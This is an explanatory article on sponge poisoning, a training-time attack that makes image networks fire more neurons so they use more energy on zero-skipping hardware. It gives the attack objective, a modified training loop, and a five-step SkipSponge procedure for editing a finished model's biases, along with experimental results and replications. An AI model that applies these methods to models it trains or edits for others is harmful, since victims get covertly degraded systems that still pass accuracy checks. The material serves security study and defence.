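# Sponge poisoning: training-time attacks that raise the energy use of neural networks

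## What is sponge poisoning, and why can training change a model's energy use?

Sponge poisoning is an attack on the training of a neural network, a program that learns a task such as recognising images by adjusting millions of internal numbers. The attacker alters the training so that the finished model is about as accurate as a normal one but uses more energy, and often more time, on every input. The extra energy use occurs on chips that save energy by skipping arithmetic on zeros. Poisoning greatly reduces the many zeros that a network normally produces as it works, so the chip can skip much less arithmetic.

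Cinà, Demontis and colleagues introduced the attack in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022). Earlier poisoning attacks tried to make a model give wrong answers, either in general or for a few chosen inputs. Sponge poisoning instead targets availability, the security term for timely and reliable access to a system, and does not try to change the answers.

### How zeros save energy

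A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers arriving from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. In image networks, the usual function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes max(0, x). It leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero, so −0.01 and −400 both become exactly 0. A neuron "fires" when its activation is not zero. The network's activation sparsity for a given input is the share of activations that are exactly zero.

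Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the next layer's sums, so a chip can skip the multiplication without changing the result. Chips that do this are called zero-skipping accelerators and are usually ASICs (circuits built for one purpose).

Suppose four neurons compute the sums 2, −1, 3 and −4. After ReLU, their activations are 2, 0, 3 and 0. The next layer has three neurons, with weights (1, 5, −2, 3), (2, −1, 1, 4) and (−1, 2, 1, −3) and no biases. Each of these three neurons multiplies the four activations by its four weights, so the layer does twelve multiplications, six of them by zero. Now suppose someone had trained the first four neurons slightly differently, so that the two negative sums were 0.1 instead.

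| | Normal training | Altered training |
|---|---|---|
| Activations entering the layer | 2, 0, 3, 0 | 2, 0.1, 3, 0.1 |
| Activation sparsity | 50% | 0% |
| Multiplications done | 6 | 12 |
| Multiplications skipped | 6 | 0 |
| The layer's three sums | −4, 7, 1 | −3.2, 7.3, 0.9 |
| Activations after ReLU | 0, 7, 1 | 0, 7.3, 0.9 |

The number of multiplications has doubled, but the second neuron still has by far the largest output. If the three outputs stood for "cat", "dog" and "horse", the answer would be "dog" both times. The chip uses as much energy to process an activation of 0.1 as an activation of 100, though the smaller one may have a negligible effect on the answer. Ordinary training rewards correct answers regardless of how many neurons fire, so an attacker can raise that number.

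The multiplications themselves use little energy. In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues assumed that one multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that fetching one number from main memory takes 1,950. At those rates, the six skipped multiplications save about 22 picojoules. An accelerator that also stores its activations in compressed form, without the zeros, fetches two numbers instead of four and saves about 3,900 picojoules, minus a little for recording where the zeros were. The paper's energy simulator, which Cinà and colleagues later used, counts both kinds of saving.

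Real networks contain enough zeros to make such hardware worth building. In *Cnvlutin* (2016), Albericio, Judd and colleagues ran a thousand photographs through six image-recognition networks of the time. On average, 44% of the multiplications in the convolutional layers, which perform most of the computation in such networks, had a zero activation as an operand. The share ranged from 37% to 50% between networks and varied little from one photograph to the next. To explain the zeros, they hypothesize that a positive activation marks the presence of a learned feature, such as an edge or a curve, and that most features are absent from most places in a picture.

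Cnvlutin was their design for exploiting this. The accelerator they started from moved its parallel lanes in lock-step, so a lane holding a zero could not run ahead of its neighbours. Cnvlutin uncouples the lanes and drops the zeros as each layer writes out its results. A stream of 1, 0, 0, 3 becomes two pairs, (1, position 0) and (3, position 3), and the positions tell the next layer which weights to use. In simulation the design ran 1.37 times as fast as its predecessor on 7% less power. Skipping 44% of all the work would allow about 1.8 times, but the chip cannot speed up the first layer, and some lanes sit idle while others finish. (Cinà and colleagues credit Cnvlutin with halving energy consumption. The twofold gain that Albericio and colleagues report is in energy multiplied by the square of the delay, a measure that counts speed heavily.)

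Whether a zero saves power or time depends on the hardware. Eyeriss, another accelerator of that period, idles its multiplier when it receives a zero, which saves power but no time. Ordinary graphics processors generally do the multiplication anyway, as Gu, Gao and colleagues point out in their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026).

Zeros among the weights are fixed once training ends, but zeros among the activations change with every input. Albericio and colleagues found no neuron that output zero for all their photographs, and only 0.6% output zero with 99% probability. The chip therefore has to detect zeros as it runs, so its energy use depends on both the input and the weights. Attackers can exploit this dependence, and researchers first did so by changing the input.

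### The forerunners: attacks through the input

In 2020, two groups showed that someone who can only send inputs to a model can make it use more resources. Shumailov and colleagues called their inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy. One of their methods starts with a pool of random images or sentences, measures or estimates how much energy the model uses on each, keeps the tenth that use the most, recombines and mutates them, and repeats the process. The other method requires access to the model's weights and adjusts an image step by step so that activations grow throughout the network.

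The best-known results concern language. Sponge sentences raised energy use and response time by a factor of about 30 on several translation models, and a 50-character input increased the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. This happened mainly because the models had more text to process and generate, not because their computations contained fewer zeros. A language model cuts text into fragments, and unfamiliar strings break into more of them. For example, one typing error increases the number of fragments in "Athazagoraphobia" from four to seven. The sponge sentences exploited this and also provoked very long outputs.

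Image classifiers usually scale every picture to the same size, so an attacker can raise energy use only by reducing the number of zeros the hardware can skip. On a simulated accelerator, this raised energy use by 1–3%. The increase was small partly because zero-skipping saved these networks little energy in the first place. With ResNet-18, a standard image network, ordinary photographs already used 87% of the energy they would have used without zero-skipping. Eliminating the saving entirely could therefore have added only about 15%, and the best sponge images added 3%.

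Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan had more success with images in *Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (2020). Between 48% and 74% of the activations in their four networks were zero, so there were more zeros to remove. Their method adjusts the pixels to increase a smooth approximation of the number of nonzero activations, while a second term keeps the predicted class the same. When the changes had to be imperceptible, activation sparsity fell by a factor of 1.16 to 1.52. When any valid image was acceptable, as for a camera whose pictures nobody looks at, it fell by a factor of 1.55 to 1.82. (A factor of 1.5 would take a network from 60% zeros to 40%.) On a simulated Cnvlutin, the time per image rose by a factor of 1.12 to 1.43 with imperceptible changes and 1.37 to 1.59 with unrestricted ones.

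Input attacks could work on image networks, at least in simulation, but Cinà and colleagues objected that they were impractical because the attacker must compute a new perturbation for every input and keep submitting such inputs to sustain the slowdown. The timings published by Krithivasan and colleagues support this objection for large images. With full access to VGG16, a large image network, their attack needed about 20 minutes on a graphics processor to prepare one photograph. By their own estimate, the Cnvlutin accelerator processes nearly 30 such photographs in 600 milliseconds. An attacker could prepare a few photographs and send them repeatedly, but some defences record past queries and block users whose queries are too similar.

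The argument that sponge images take a lot of computation to find has since weakened. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes much simpler methods that find them in a fraction of the time needed by the methods of Shumailov and colleagues. The resulting images make about as many neurons fire, or more. The attacker must still keep sending these images, however. Changing the model's weights instead removes that need, because every ordinary input from any user then uses extra energy.

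### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can do, what the attacker wants, and what the victim does in defence. For sponge poisoning, Cinà and colleagues start from a common commercial arrangement in which a company without the expensive hardware needed to train a large network hires a contractor to train it. The company supplies the training data, a minimum accuracy, and perhaps a description of the network it wants. The attacker is either the contractor or someone who has broken into the exchange between the two.

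When the model comes back, the company tests it on images that the attacker has never seen. If the accuracy meets the requirement, the company puts the model into service on a zero-skipping accelerator. The attack is designed to pass this test by raising energy use without losing much accuracy. A more careful company may also limit energy use, in which case the attacker has to keep the increase within that limit.

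The other setting is federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model together, each computing changes to the weights on their own data and sending in only those changes. Because a dishonest participant controls only a small part of this process, Cinà and colleagues restricted their attacker to interfering on a small share of the training samples, between 5% and 15% in their main experiments. A contractor who runs the entire training has no such restriction, so the experiments understate what an attacker can do when training is outsourced. They only approximate federated learning, because the published algorithm is one continuous training run, without the step in which a server merges the participants' changes.

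The attacker's goal depends on where the model runs. On a battery-powered device such as a wearable health monitor, extra energy per prediction drains the battery sooner. In automatic trading or driving, the damage comes from delay, which heat can worsen because processors slow down when they get too hot. If a web service's model needs more work per query, an ordinary denial-of-service attack can overwhelm the service with fewer queries. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) applies the idea to models that interpret sensor data. The poisoned model passes its functional tests, and the higher energy consumption and slower responses build up only in use.

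### Altered updates, unaltered data

Sponge poisoning, as Cinà and colleagues built it, works at a different point from many other poisoning attacks, which contaminate the training data. In those attacks, the attacker adds doctored images or false labels to the training set, and an unaltered training program learns the wrong patterns from them.

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps called updates. For each update, the program measures how wrong the network's answers are on some samples, works out which way to shift each weight to reduce the error, and shifts the weights a little in that direction. The sponge-poisoning program does the same for most samples. For a sample on the attacker's list, it also computes the direction that would make more neurons fire on that sample, and shifts the weights along a mixture of the two directions. This changes the update but not the sample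 or its label, so the picture of the parrot stays the same and is still labeled "parrot".

The original paper's wording can be confusing. Its abstract describes sponge examples as something an attacker can inject at training time, and the paper calls the listed samples the "poisoning set", although none of them are poisoned. The abstract of the journal version, *Energy-latency attacks via sponge poisoning* (2025), is more exact and says the attacker controls "only a few model updates during training". Wang, Huang and colleagues applied the attack to mobile devices in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023). Their abstract refers to "feeding the model with poisoned examples", but their review of earlier work correctly describes direct interference with the model's parameters. Gu and colleagues list "a poisoned training set" among the ways latency attacks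 in general reach a model, but that phrase does not describe sponge poisoning.

The attacker must be able to alter the training program or the updates that pass through it. Planting images on a website for others to collect as training data would not be enough. Cinà and colleagues left to future work whether bad data alone could produce the same effect when the training program has not been tampered with. When a victim outsources training, the training set is the victim's own, and checking it image by image would reveal nothing, because the attacker has changed only the weights.

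## How does the attack work, and how much energy did it add in the original experiments?

A training program works towards an objective, a single number that it makes as small as it can by adjusting the weights. For an image classifier this number is usually the classification loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Cinà and colleagues subtract from it an estimate of how many neurons fire:

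minimise over w: Σ L(x, y, w) over all training samples − λ · Σ E(x, w) over the listed samples

x is an image, y is its label and w is the network's weights. L is the classification loss and E is the energy term. The attacker's list contains a share p of the training samples. Because E is subtracted, the program can lower the total either by classifying more accurately or by making more neurons fire on the listed samples. λ (lambda) sets how much the energy term counts relative to the classification loss.

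The training loop differs from an ordinary one in a single branch:

1. Start from random weights.
2. Take a training sample and compute the gradient of L, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises.
3. If the sample is not on the list, move the weights a small step against the gradient: w ← w − α∇L, where α is the step size.
4. If the sample is on the list, compute the gradient of E as well and use both: w ← w − α(∇L − λ∇E).
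5. Go through the whole training set N times, then hand over the weights.

The second gradient requires one more forward and backward pass for each listed sample. If every pass takes the same time, listing 5% of the samples adds about 5% to the training computation. Cinà and colleagues also divide E by the number of weights in the network. One image can make tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons fire, and a raw count that large would dominate the classification loss, which starts at about 2.3 when a network assigns equal probability to ten classes.

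### Choosing what to maximise

The ℓ2 norm of the activations, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, is a poor choice for E because it does not measure how many activations a zero-skipping chip can skip. Shumailov and colleagues had used this norm for sponge images, and *The SpongeNet Attack* (2024) recounts that their gradient-based method increased the magnitude of the activations. The activations 10, 0, 0 and 0 have a norm of 10 even though the chip can skip three of them, whereas 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a norm of only 2 and the chip can skip none. A program can therefore maximise the norm by increasing the activations of a few neurons that are already active, which gives the chip no extra work.

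The ℓ2 norm also conflicts with weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks all weights slightly at each step to keep the network from memorising its training images. Increasing the norm means making activations larger, which generally requires larger weights.

Counting the non-zero activations avoids both problems. This count, the ℓ0 norm, is 1 for the activations (10, 0, 0, 0) and 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1). Halving every activation does not change the count, so it does not interfere with weight decay. But gradient-based training cannot use the count directly. Each activation's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 when the activation leaves zero and is flat everywhere else, so its slope does not show which way to move a weight.

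Cinà and colleagues therefore replace the jump with a smooth curve. An activation φ (phi) contributes

φ² / (φ² + σ)

to the count, where σ (sigma) is a small positive number. E is the sum of these contributions over all neurons in all layers. With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0 contributes 0, an activation of 0.01 contributes 0.0001/0.0002 = 0.5, and an activation of 2 contributes 4/4.0001, or almost exactly 1. (Cinà and colleagues call the result an unbiased estimate of the true count. Strictly, it always falls a little short, because no firing neuron ever contributes a full 1.)

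A smaller σ brings the curve closer to the true count but makes it harder to optimize. The slope of the curve is 2σφ/(φ² + σ)². For positive activations, it is greatest at φ = √(σ/3).

| σ | Contribution of φ = 0.01 | Slope at φ = 0.01 | Steepest at φ = | Slope there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.0058 | 65 |
| 0.0000000001 | 0.999999 | 0.0002 | 0.0000058 | 65,000 |

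With σ = 0.1, an activation of 0.01 hardly counts as firing, although the chip has to process it like any other. The program then gains more by enlarging activations that are already well above zero, much as it would with the ℓ2 norm. With σ = 0.0001, the slope is steep for activations just above zero and negligible for large ones (0.000025 at φ = 2), so the program raises almost only the activations of neurons that barely fire. With σ at one ten-billionth, the slope is enormous for activations extremely close to zero and negligible for all others. This fits the results of Cinà and colleagues, who varied σ between 0.1 and that smallest value and found that energy use rose most for fairly small values and less at both extremes. They settled on values between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

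At exactly φ = 0 the slope is zero, whatever the value of σ. ReLU also blocks the gradient when a neuron's sum is negative. The energy term therefore cannot act on a neuron directly through images for which the neuron outputs zero, only through images on which it fires weakly. Updates from those images tend to raise the neuron's bias and the weights on its active inputs. The higher bias also raises the sum on other images, turning some slightly negative sums positive. In a convolutional layer the same weights apply at every position, so an update from one position affects all the others. This mechanism would not work on neurons that never fire, but Albericio and colleagues had found none in the networks they examined.

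### The experiments

Cinà and colleagues trained two standard image networks, ResNet18 (about 11 million weights) and VGG16 (about 138 million), on three datasets. CIFAR10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten equally common classes. GTSRB has German traffic signs of 43 kinds. CelebA has more than 200,000 celebrity portraits, which the researchers sorted into eight classes by whether the person wears heavy makeup, smiles, and has a slightly open mouth. Some classes in GTSRB and CelebA are much more common than others, and the researchers expected this to make it harder to raise energy use without losing accuracy. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, or 64 by 64 for CelebA, and training took 100 passes through each dataset.

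All the energy figures come from the simulator that Shumailov and colleagues built. Cinà and colleagues report two quantities. The energy ratio is the estimated energy with zero-skipping divided by the estimated energy without it, so a ratio of 1 means zero-skipping saves no energy. The energy increase is the poisoned model's energy use divided by the clean model's, both with zero-skipping.

They chose σ and λ by trying many values on only 100 images per task, reasoning that an attacker may have little data. Accuracy measured on 100 images can easily be off by three percentage points, but the curves were almost the same when they repeated the comparison on the full test sets.

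The first version of the attack used the ℓ2 norm as its energy term and produced little or no increase in energy use. Across twelve runs, the poisoned models used 0.75 to 1.01 times as much energy as the clean ones. The worst result for the attacker was VGG16 on CelebA with 5% of the samples selected for the attack, where energy use fell by a quarter and accuracy dropped from 77% to 19%.

The approximate ℓ0 count raised energy use in every case, by a factor of 1.12 to 1.54 with λ = 1. Stronger settings (λ = 2.5 for CIFAR10 and CelebA, and 5 or 10 for GTSRB) raised it by a factor of 1.22 to 1.57. The table gives the results for the stronger settings with 15% of the samples listed, next to the ℓ2 results for the same share.

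| Task and network | Increase with ℓ2 | Increase with ℓ0 | Highest possible increase | Energy ratio, clean → poisoned (ℓ0) | Accuracy, clean → poisoned (ℓ0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 0.749 → 0.922 | 92.3% → 90.9% |
| CIFAR10, VGG16 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.45 | 0.689 → 0.894 | 88.0% → 87.9% |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 0.767 → 0.967 | 94.7% → 92.9% |
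| GTSRB, VGG16 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 0.708 → 0.956 | 93.3% → 93.2% |
| CelebA, ResNet18 | 1.01 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 0.673 → 0.978 | 76.2% → 78.1% |
| CelebA, VGG16 | 0.77 | 1.57 | 1.59 | 0.627 → 0.984 | 77.1% → 79.7% |

### The ceiling on the energy increase

A clean model and its poisoned version have the same layers, so without zero-skipping they would do the same number of multiplications and use the same energy, U. With zero-skipping, the clean model uses rU, where r is its energy ratio, and the poisoned model uses at most U, when there is nothing to skip. Poisoning can therefore raise energy use by a factor of at most U/(rU) = 1/r.

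For VGG16 on CelebA, the limit is 1/0.627, or about 1.59. The attack reached 1.57, removing 96% of the hardware's energy saving. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, the limit is 1/0.749, or about 1.34, and the attack reached 1.23, removing 69% of the saving. The increases are largest on CelebA partly because zeros saved more energy there to begin with, and partly because the attack removed a larger share of that saving.

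No refinement of the method can exceed this limit on the same network and hardware. The attack can double energy use only if the clean model's ratio is 0.5 or less, and none of the six clean models had a ratio close to that. On a chip that skips no zeros, r is 1 and the attack adds no energy use. Sponge sentences can exceed the limit because they give a language model more text to process, which raises U itself.

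### Why a short list of samples is enough

Tripling the share of listed samples from 5% to 15% made almost no difference to the energy increase. With the stronger settings, the increase changed by at most 0.016, and with λ = 1 it fell slightly in five of the six cases. Raising λ from 1 to 2.5 had a much larger effect. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10 with 15% of samples listed, the increase went from 1.12 to 1.23.

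Several features of the method probably account for this. Even 5% of CIFAR10's 50,000 training images is 2,500 images, so over 100 rounds of training the program applies the energy term 250,000 times. The weights it changes also process every other image. The ordinary training steps in between do little to undo the change, because the classification loss doesn't penalize neurons for firing. Once most neurons fire well above zero, the energy term's curve is nearly flat, so applying it to more images has little further effect.

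The arrangement of the training data may also matter. The published algorithm handles one sample at a time, but the experiments used batches of 512. If the listed samples are scattered at random, a batch contains about 26 of them at p = 5%, and a batch with none is extremely rare. If the program makes one update per batch, the attacker then has a small influence on practically every update. This is better for the attacker than fully controlling only a few updates, as a dishonest participant in federated learning might. The small effect of p is good evidence that few samples suffice, but weaker evidence that few updates do.

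### Where the zeros disappear

Cinà and colleagues compared the share of firing neurons in each layer of the clean and poisoned networks. The share hardly changed in the convolutional layers, because their outputs are sums of many products and are almost never exactly zero, even in a clean network. The change was in the ReLU and max-pooling layers, which both take a maximum. Max-pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. After a ReLU, a max-pooling output fires if any value in its block is nonzero.

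In some ReLU layers of VGG16, the share of firing neurons reached 100%. In ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10, the effect was strongest near the input. The share rose from about 50% to about 90% in the first ReLU layer, but by only about 10 percentage points in the last. On CelebA, all the ReLU layers changed a great deal. Cinà and colleagues suggest that larger images may make the attack more effective, and the CelebA images had four times as many pixels as those in the other two datasets. But CelebA also had three to four times as many training images and a different kind of task, and three datasets are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

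### Why accuracy survives, and sometimes rises

Accuracy changed little with the ℓ0 term. On CIFAR10 and GTSRB, the stronger settings lowered accuracy in every run, by at most 2.4 percentage points. Larger values of λ made training unstable and reduced accuracy further, which limits how far an attacker can raise λ. An attacker can also choose a smaller λ to keep energy use within a victim's limit.

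On CelebA, accuracy rose by about two to three points in all eight poisoned runs. Cinà and colleagues conjecture that the energy term and weight decay together improve the network. The energy term tends to make every neuron fire while weight decay keeps the weights small, so training may produce a network that relies on many neurons with small weights. Such a network would respond more smoothly to small changes in the image and might do better on images it has not seen. They suggest that a similar term could help in training networks generally.

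The conjecture is plausible, but these results only weakly support it. The tables give one figure for each setting and don't show how much accuracy varies when the same training starts from different random weights. All eight CelebA gains are measured against the same two clean networks, one for each architecture, so two unlucky clean runs would produce the same pattern. This hardly matters for the attack itself, because a victim who checks only accuracy would have no reason to reject the CelebA models, which scored higher than the clean ones.

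### Energy and delay

The experiments did not measure latency. Cinà and colleagues describe the threat as both higher energy use and slower predictions, but their tables report only energy and accuracy. They revised the paper four times between March 2022 and April 2025, and in the final abstract they still state that poisoning worsens latency without giving a measurement.

Whether a poisoned model runs slower depends on whether the chip saves time by skipping zeros. Krithivasan and colleagues found that when a clean VGG16 classified photographs on an accelerator designed to exploit sparsity, the time per image rose in proportion as activation sparsity fell. A poisoned model should therefore be slower on such a chip. The slowdown can be at most the time without zero-skipping divided by the clean model's time with it, a limit of the same form as the one for energy. The energy figures are not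 a direct measure of this slowdown, because the simulator's energy total includes fetching numbers from memory. On a design like Eyeriss, where zeros save power but not time, a poisoned model could use more energy without running slower.

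## Does the attack work on real devices and in other forms?

The original energy figures all come from a simulator. In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues tried the attack on two phones, using MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, image networks small enough for mobile use. One phone had a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, Qualcomm's latest processor when they chose it. The other had a Snapdragon 845, from the first generation of phone chips with hardware acceleration for neural networks.

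### Measurements on phones

Wang and colleagues trained the networks on CIFAR10 with 25% of the samples listed, and used the simulator to choose the attack settings. They then charged each phone fully, switched it to flight mode and dimmed the screen. Each phone classified the 10,000 test images 100 times in a row, after which they read the battery percentage. Their app also logged the battery's voltage and current after every 100 images.

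The table compares clean and poisoned models. The power and time figures exclude the first ten rounds, which the researchers logged separately because the phones slow down once they get hot. The last column shows the change in energy, calculated by multiplying power by time.

| Chip and network | Battery used | Average power | Running time | Change in logged energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV3 (λ = 20) | 16% → 21% | 6.32 → 7.08 W | 37.2 → 33.9 min | +2% |
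| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV2 (λ = 10) | 16% → 20% | 6.99 → 6.89 W | 27.0 → 27.1 min | −1% |
| 845, MobileNetV3 (λ = 20) | 16% → 18% | 3.40 → 3.45 W | 24.0 → 23.6 min | 0% |
| 845, MobileNetV2 (λ = 10) | 14% → 16% | 3.39 → 3.28 W | 19.3 → 20.1 min | +1% |

The two kinds of measurement give different results. According to the battery percentage, poisoning raised MobileNetV3's energy use on the newer chip by almost a third. According to the logs, the poisoned model drew 12% more power but finished 9% sooner, so it used only about 2% more energy. For MobileNetV2 on the same chip, the increase was a quarter according to the battery percentage, but the logs show none. Adding back the first ten rounds hardly changes the result.

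The logs do not match the battery display, even for the clean model. The logged current for MobileNetV3 on the newer phone adds up to about 23% of the battery's stated capacity of 4,600 milliampere-hours, but the displayed charge fell by only 16 percentage points. For the poisoned model, the figures are about 23.5% and 21 points. At least one of the instruments is therefore unreliable. Each setting also has only one result, so there is no way to tell how much the readings vary between identical runs.

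Wang and colleagues conclude that chips with more advanced accelerators may be more vulnerable, which fits their battery readings. They draw no firm conclusion about the Snapdragon 845, and their evidence that phone chips skip zeros comes from another manufacturer's chip, Samsung's Exynos 9820. That chip performs 3.6 trillion operations per second per watt on a network with no zero weights and 11.5 trillion when 75% of the weights are zero. But sponge poisoning removes zeros from the activations, and a chip that skips zero weights may not skip zero activations.

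*The SkipSponge Attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2025) reports that a second phone study, by Paul and Kourtellis in 2023, found that sponge poisoning lengthened inference by 13% on average and drained the battery 15% faster on low-end devices. Wang and colleagues' battery percentages show an effect in the same direction. However, the two studies disagree on delay, because the newer phone in Wang and colleagues' study finished its MobileNetV3 runs faster with every poisoned model than with the clean one.

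### Which hardware skips zeros

Ordinary graphics processors generally multiply by zeros anyway because of the software they run. The usual program for multiplying two matrices, called a dense kernel, performs every multiplication in a fixed pattern. To benefit from scattered zeros, it would have to find them and regroup the remaining work. The saving therefore depends on support in both the chip and the kernel, as Gu and colleagues note. A poisoned model should use about as much energy as a clean one on a standard graphics processor running standard software.

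Small differences in energy use are also hard to measure on real hardware. Shumailov and colleagues found direct energy readings from a graphics processor unreliable for image models, partly because temperature affects them, so they built their simulator. The wearable-sensor study, *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, measured energy on a desktop computer with a graphics card, and some values were too small for its software to register.

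The accelerators the simulator models mostly exist only as designs. Te Lintelo and colleagues looked up the zero-skipping chips discussed in earlier sponge papers and found that nobody had built the ones they cite. The chips' designers had checked performance in simulators and estimated energy use with design software.

### Two repeats of the attack with very different results

Even in simulation, the size of the effect varies widely. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, compared sponge poisoning with several input attacks on ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2. They used CIFAR10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. The table gives their estimates of average energy per image in millijoules, with the most effective input attack in the last column. "Uniform images" are almost a single colour.

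| Network and dataset | Clean model | Sponge poisoning | Best input attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 50.57 | 50.88 (+0.6%) | 51.66 (+2.2%), uniform images |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 50.86 | 51.30 (+0.9%) | 52.43 (+3.1%), uniform images |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR10 | 82.23 | 83.03 (+1.0%) | 82.88 (+0.8%), method of Krithivasan and colleagues |
| MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet | 82.34 | 84.29 (+2.4%) | 82.79 (+0.5%), uniform images |

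Brachemi Meftah and colleagues report that poisoning increased energy use by up to 2 mJ. This figure is rounded from the bottom row of the table, where energy use rose by 1.95 mJ from a baseline of 82.34 mJ and accuracy fell from 72.7% to 70.9%. In the other three rows, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points or less. Poisoning had more effect than the input attacks on MobileNet-V2, but less than uniform images on ResNet-18.

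te Lintelo and colleagues also repeated the attack, using the code that Cinà and colleagues had published, and their results are far larger. With λ = 2.5 and 5% of the samples listed, energy use on CIFAR10 rose by 22.6% for ResNet-18 and 32.6% for VGG16, close to the original results. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 used 24.8% more energy, compared with 0.9% in the other repeat.

Part of the gap comes from the clean models. The clean ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 had an energy ratio of 0.87 in the comparison by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues and 0.75 in the original experiments, so poisoning could add at most 15% to its energy use instead of 34%. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues may have enlarged all the images to one size. Their estimates for the two datasets are almost equal, although Tiny ImageNet pictures have four times as many pixels as CIFAR10 pictures, and 0.87 is also the ratio Shumailov and colleagues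 found for ResNet-18 on full-sized photographs.

The lower ceiling cannot explain the rest, because the attack also fell much further short of it. It removed about 4% of the hardware's energy saving for ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, whereas Cinà and colleagues had removed 69%. The training settings may be responsible. Two months earlier, *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) had reported clean models with the same accuracy and energy ratios, trained on CIFAR10 with a step size of 0.001, whereas te Lintelo and colleagues used 0.1. If the poisoned model in the comparison was also trained with the smaller step size, the energy term would have changed the weights much less.

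When te Lintelo and colleagues repeated the attack, their energy results matched the original ones more closely than their accuracy results did. ResNet-18 lost one to three percentage points of accuracy on the three colour datasets. VGG16 fell from 91% to 86% on CIFAR10, from 88% to 74% on the traffic signs of GTSRB and from 55% to 44% on Tiny ImageNet. In the original experiments by Cinà and colleagues, VGG16 lost almost no accuracy on CIFAR10 and GTSRB. A customer whose contract sets a minimum accuracy would probably reject a model that had lost 14 points.

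### SkipSponge: editing a finished model

Sponge poisoning requires control over training, but SkipSponge, which te Lintelo and colleagues first described in *The SpongeNet Attack*, changes only the biases of a model that has already been trained. The attacker needs the model's weights and a small sample of suitable data. An outsider could download a popular model, alter it and upload it again, or an employee could alter a company's own model.

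The attack has five steps:

1. Find the layers that produce zeros, which in these networks are the ReLU layers.
2. Find the layer just before each of them, whose biases affect which sums are negative. Start with the one nearest the input.
3. Run a small sample of data through the model and record the values associated with each bias.
4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of those values, and put the biases in order, with the most negative mean first.
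5. Raise the first bias by a fraction of its standard deviation, then measure accuracy and estimated energy. Keep going until accuracy has fallen too far, energy use drops or the bias has risen by two standard deviations. Undo a step that costs too much accuracy or lowers energy use, and move to the next bias.

Suppose the sums that share a bias are normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. About 16% are positive, so the ReLU outputs zero for the other 84%. Raising the bias by 0.5 makes 31% of the sums positive, and raising it by 1 makes half of them positive. Raising it by 2, the limit of two standard deviations, makes 84% positive.

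In the main experiments, te Lintelo and colleagues raised biases by half a standard deviation at a time and allowed performance to fall by 5%. They tested image classifiers and two kinds of network that produce images: generative adversarial networks (GANs), which create or alter pictures, and autoencoders, which compress a picture and reconstruct it. The table shows some of the increases in simulated energy.

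| Network and dataset | SkipSponge | Sponge poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | +4.0% | +32.6% |
| VGG16, GTSRB | +6.5% | +25.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | +3.0% | +22.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | +1.4% | +24.8% |
| VGG16, MNIST (handwritten digits) | +11.8% | +8.9% |
| StarGAN, changing the apparent age of faces | +4.8% | +1.5% |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | +13.1% | +4.4% |

Across all the tests, SkipSponge raised energy use by 1.4% to 13.1%, and sponge poisoning raised it by 0.1% to 38.6%. For classifiers of colour images, sponge poisoning had several times the effect of SkipSponge, even when te Lintelo and colleagues adjusted SkipSponge to reduce accuracy by the same amount. With VGG16 on GTSRB at 74% accuracy, SkipSponge added 10.9% and sponge poisoning 25.8%. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 at 91%, the increases were 2.1% and 22.6%.

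The difference probably arises because sponge poisoning trains all the weights together, so later layers can adapt to the extra activity in earlier ones. SkipSponge changes the values that reach later layers without retraining those layers. On VGG16, accuracy fell to the permitted limit as soon as the attack had finished with the first layer, so the attack could then raise only biases that did not affect accuracy. Most of the extra energy use came from the first few layers, which also have the most activations.

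SkipSponge had a larger effect than sponge poisoning on every GAN and autoencoder. Its images also stayed closer to the clean model's, and 47 volunteers picked them as the closer match in 87% of comparisons with images from sponge poisoning. This test favours SkipSponge because it starts from the clean StarGAN and stops when its images drift too far from the originals. Sponge poisoning trains a new StarGAN from scratch, and even two clean training runs would not produce identical images. A victim who has never had a clean version could not make this comparison.

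The attack needs very little data. On VGG16 with CIFAR10, five images raised energy use by 3.3%, and accuracy fell from 91% to 88%. With 1% of the training set, or 500 images, the increase was 4.0% and accuracy was 89%. Using more data raised energy use by at most another half a percentage point and lowered accuracy further.

### A backdoor that raises energy use on demand

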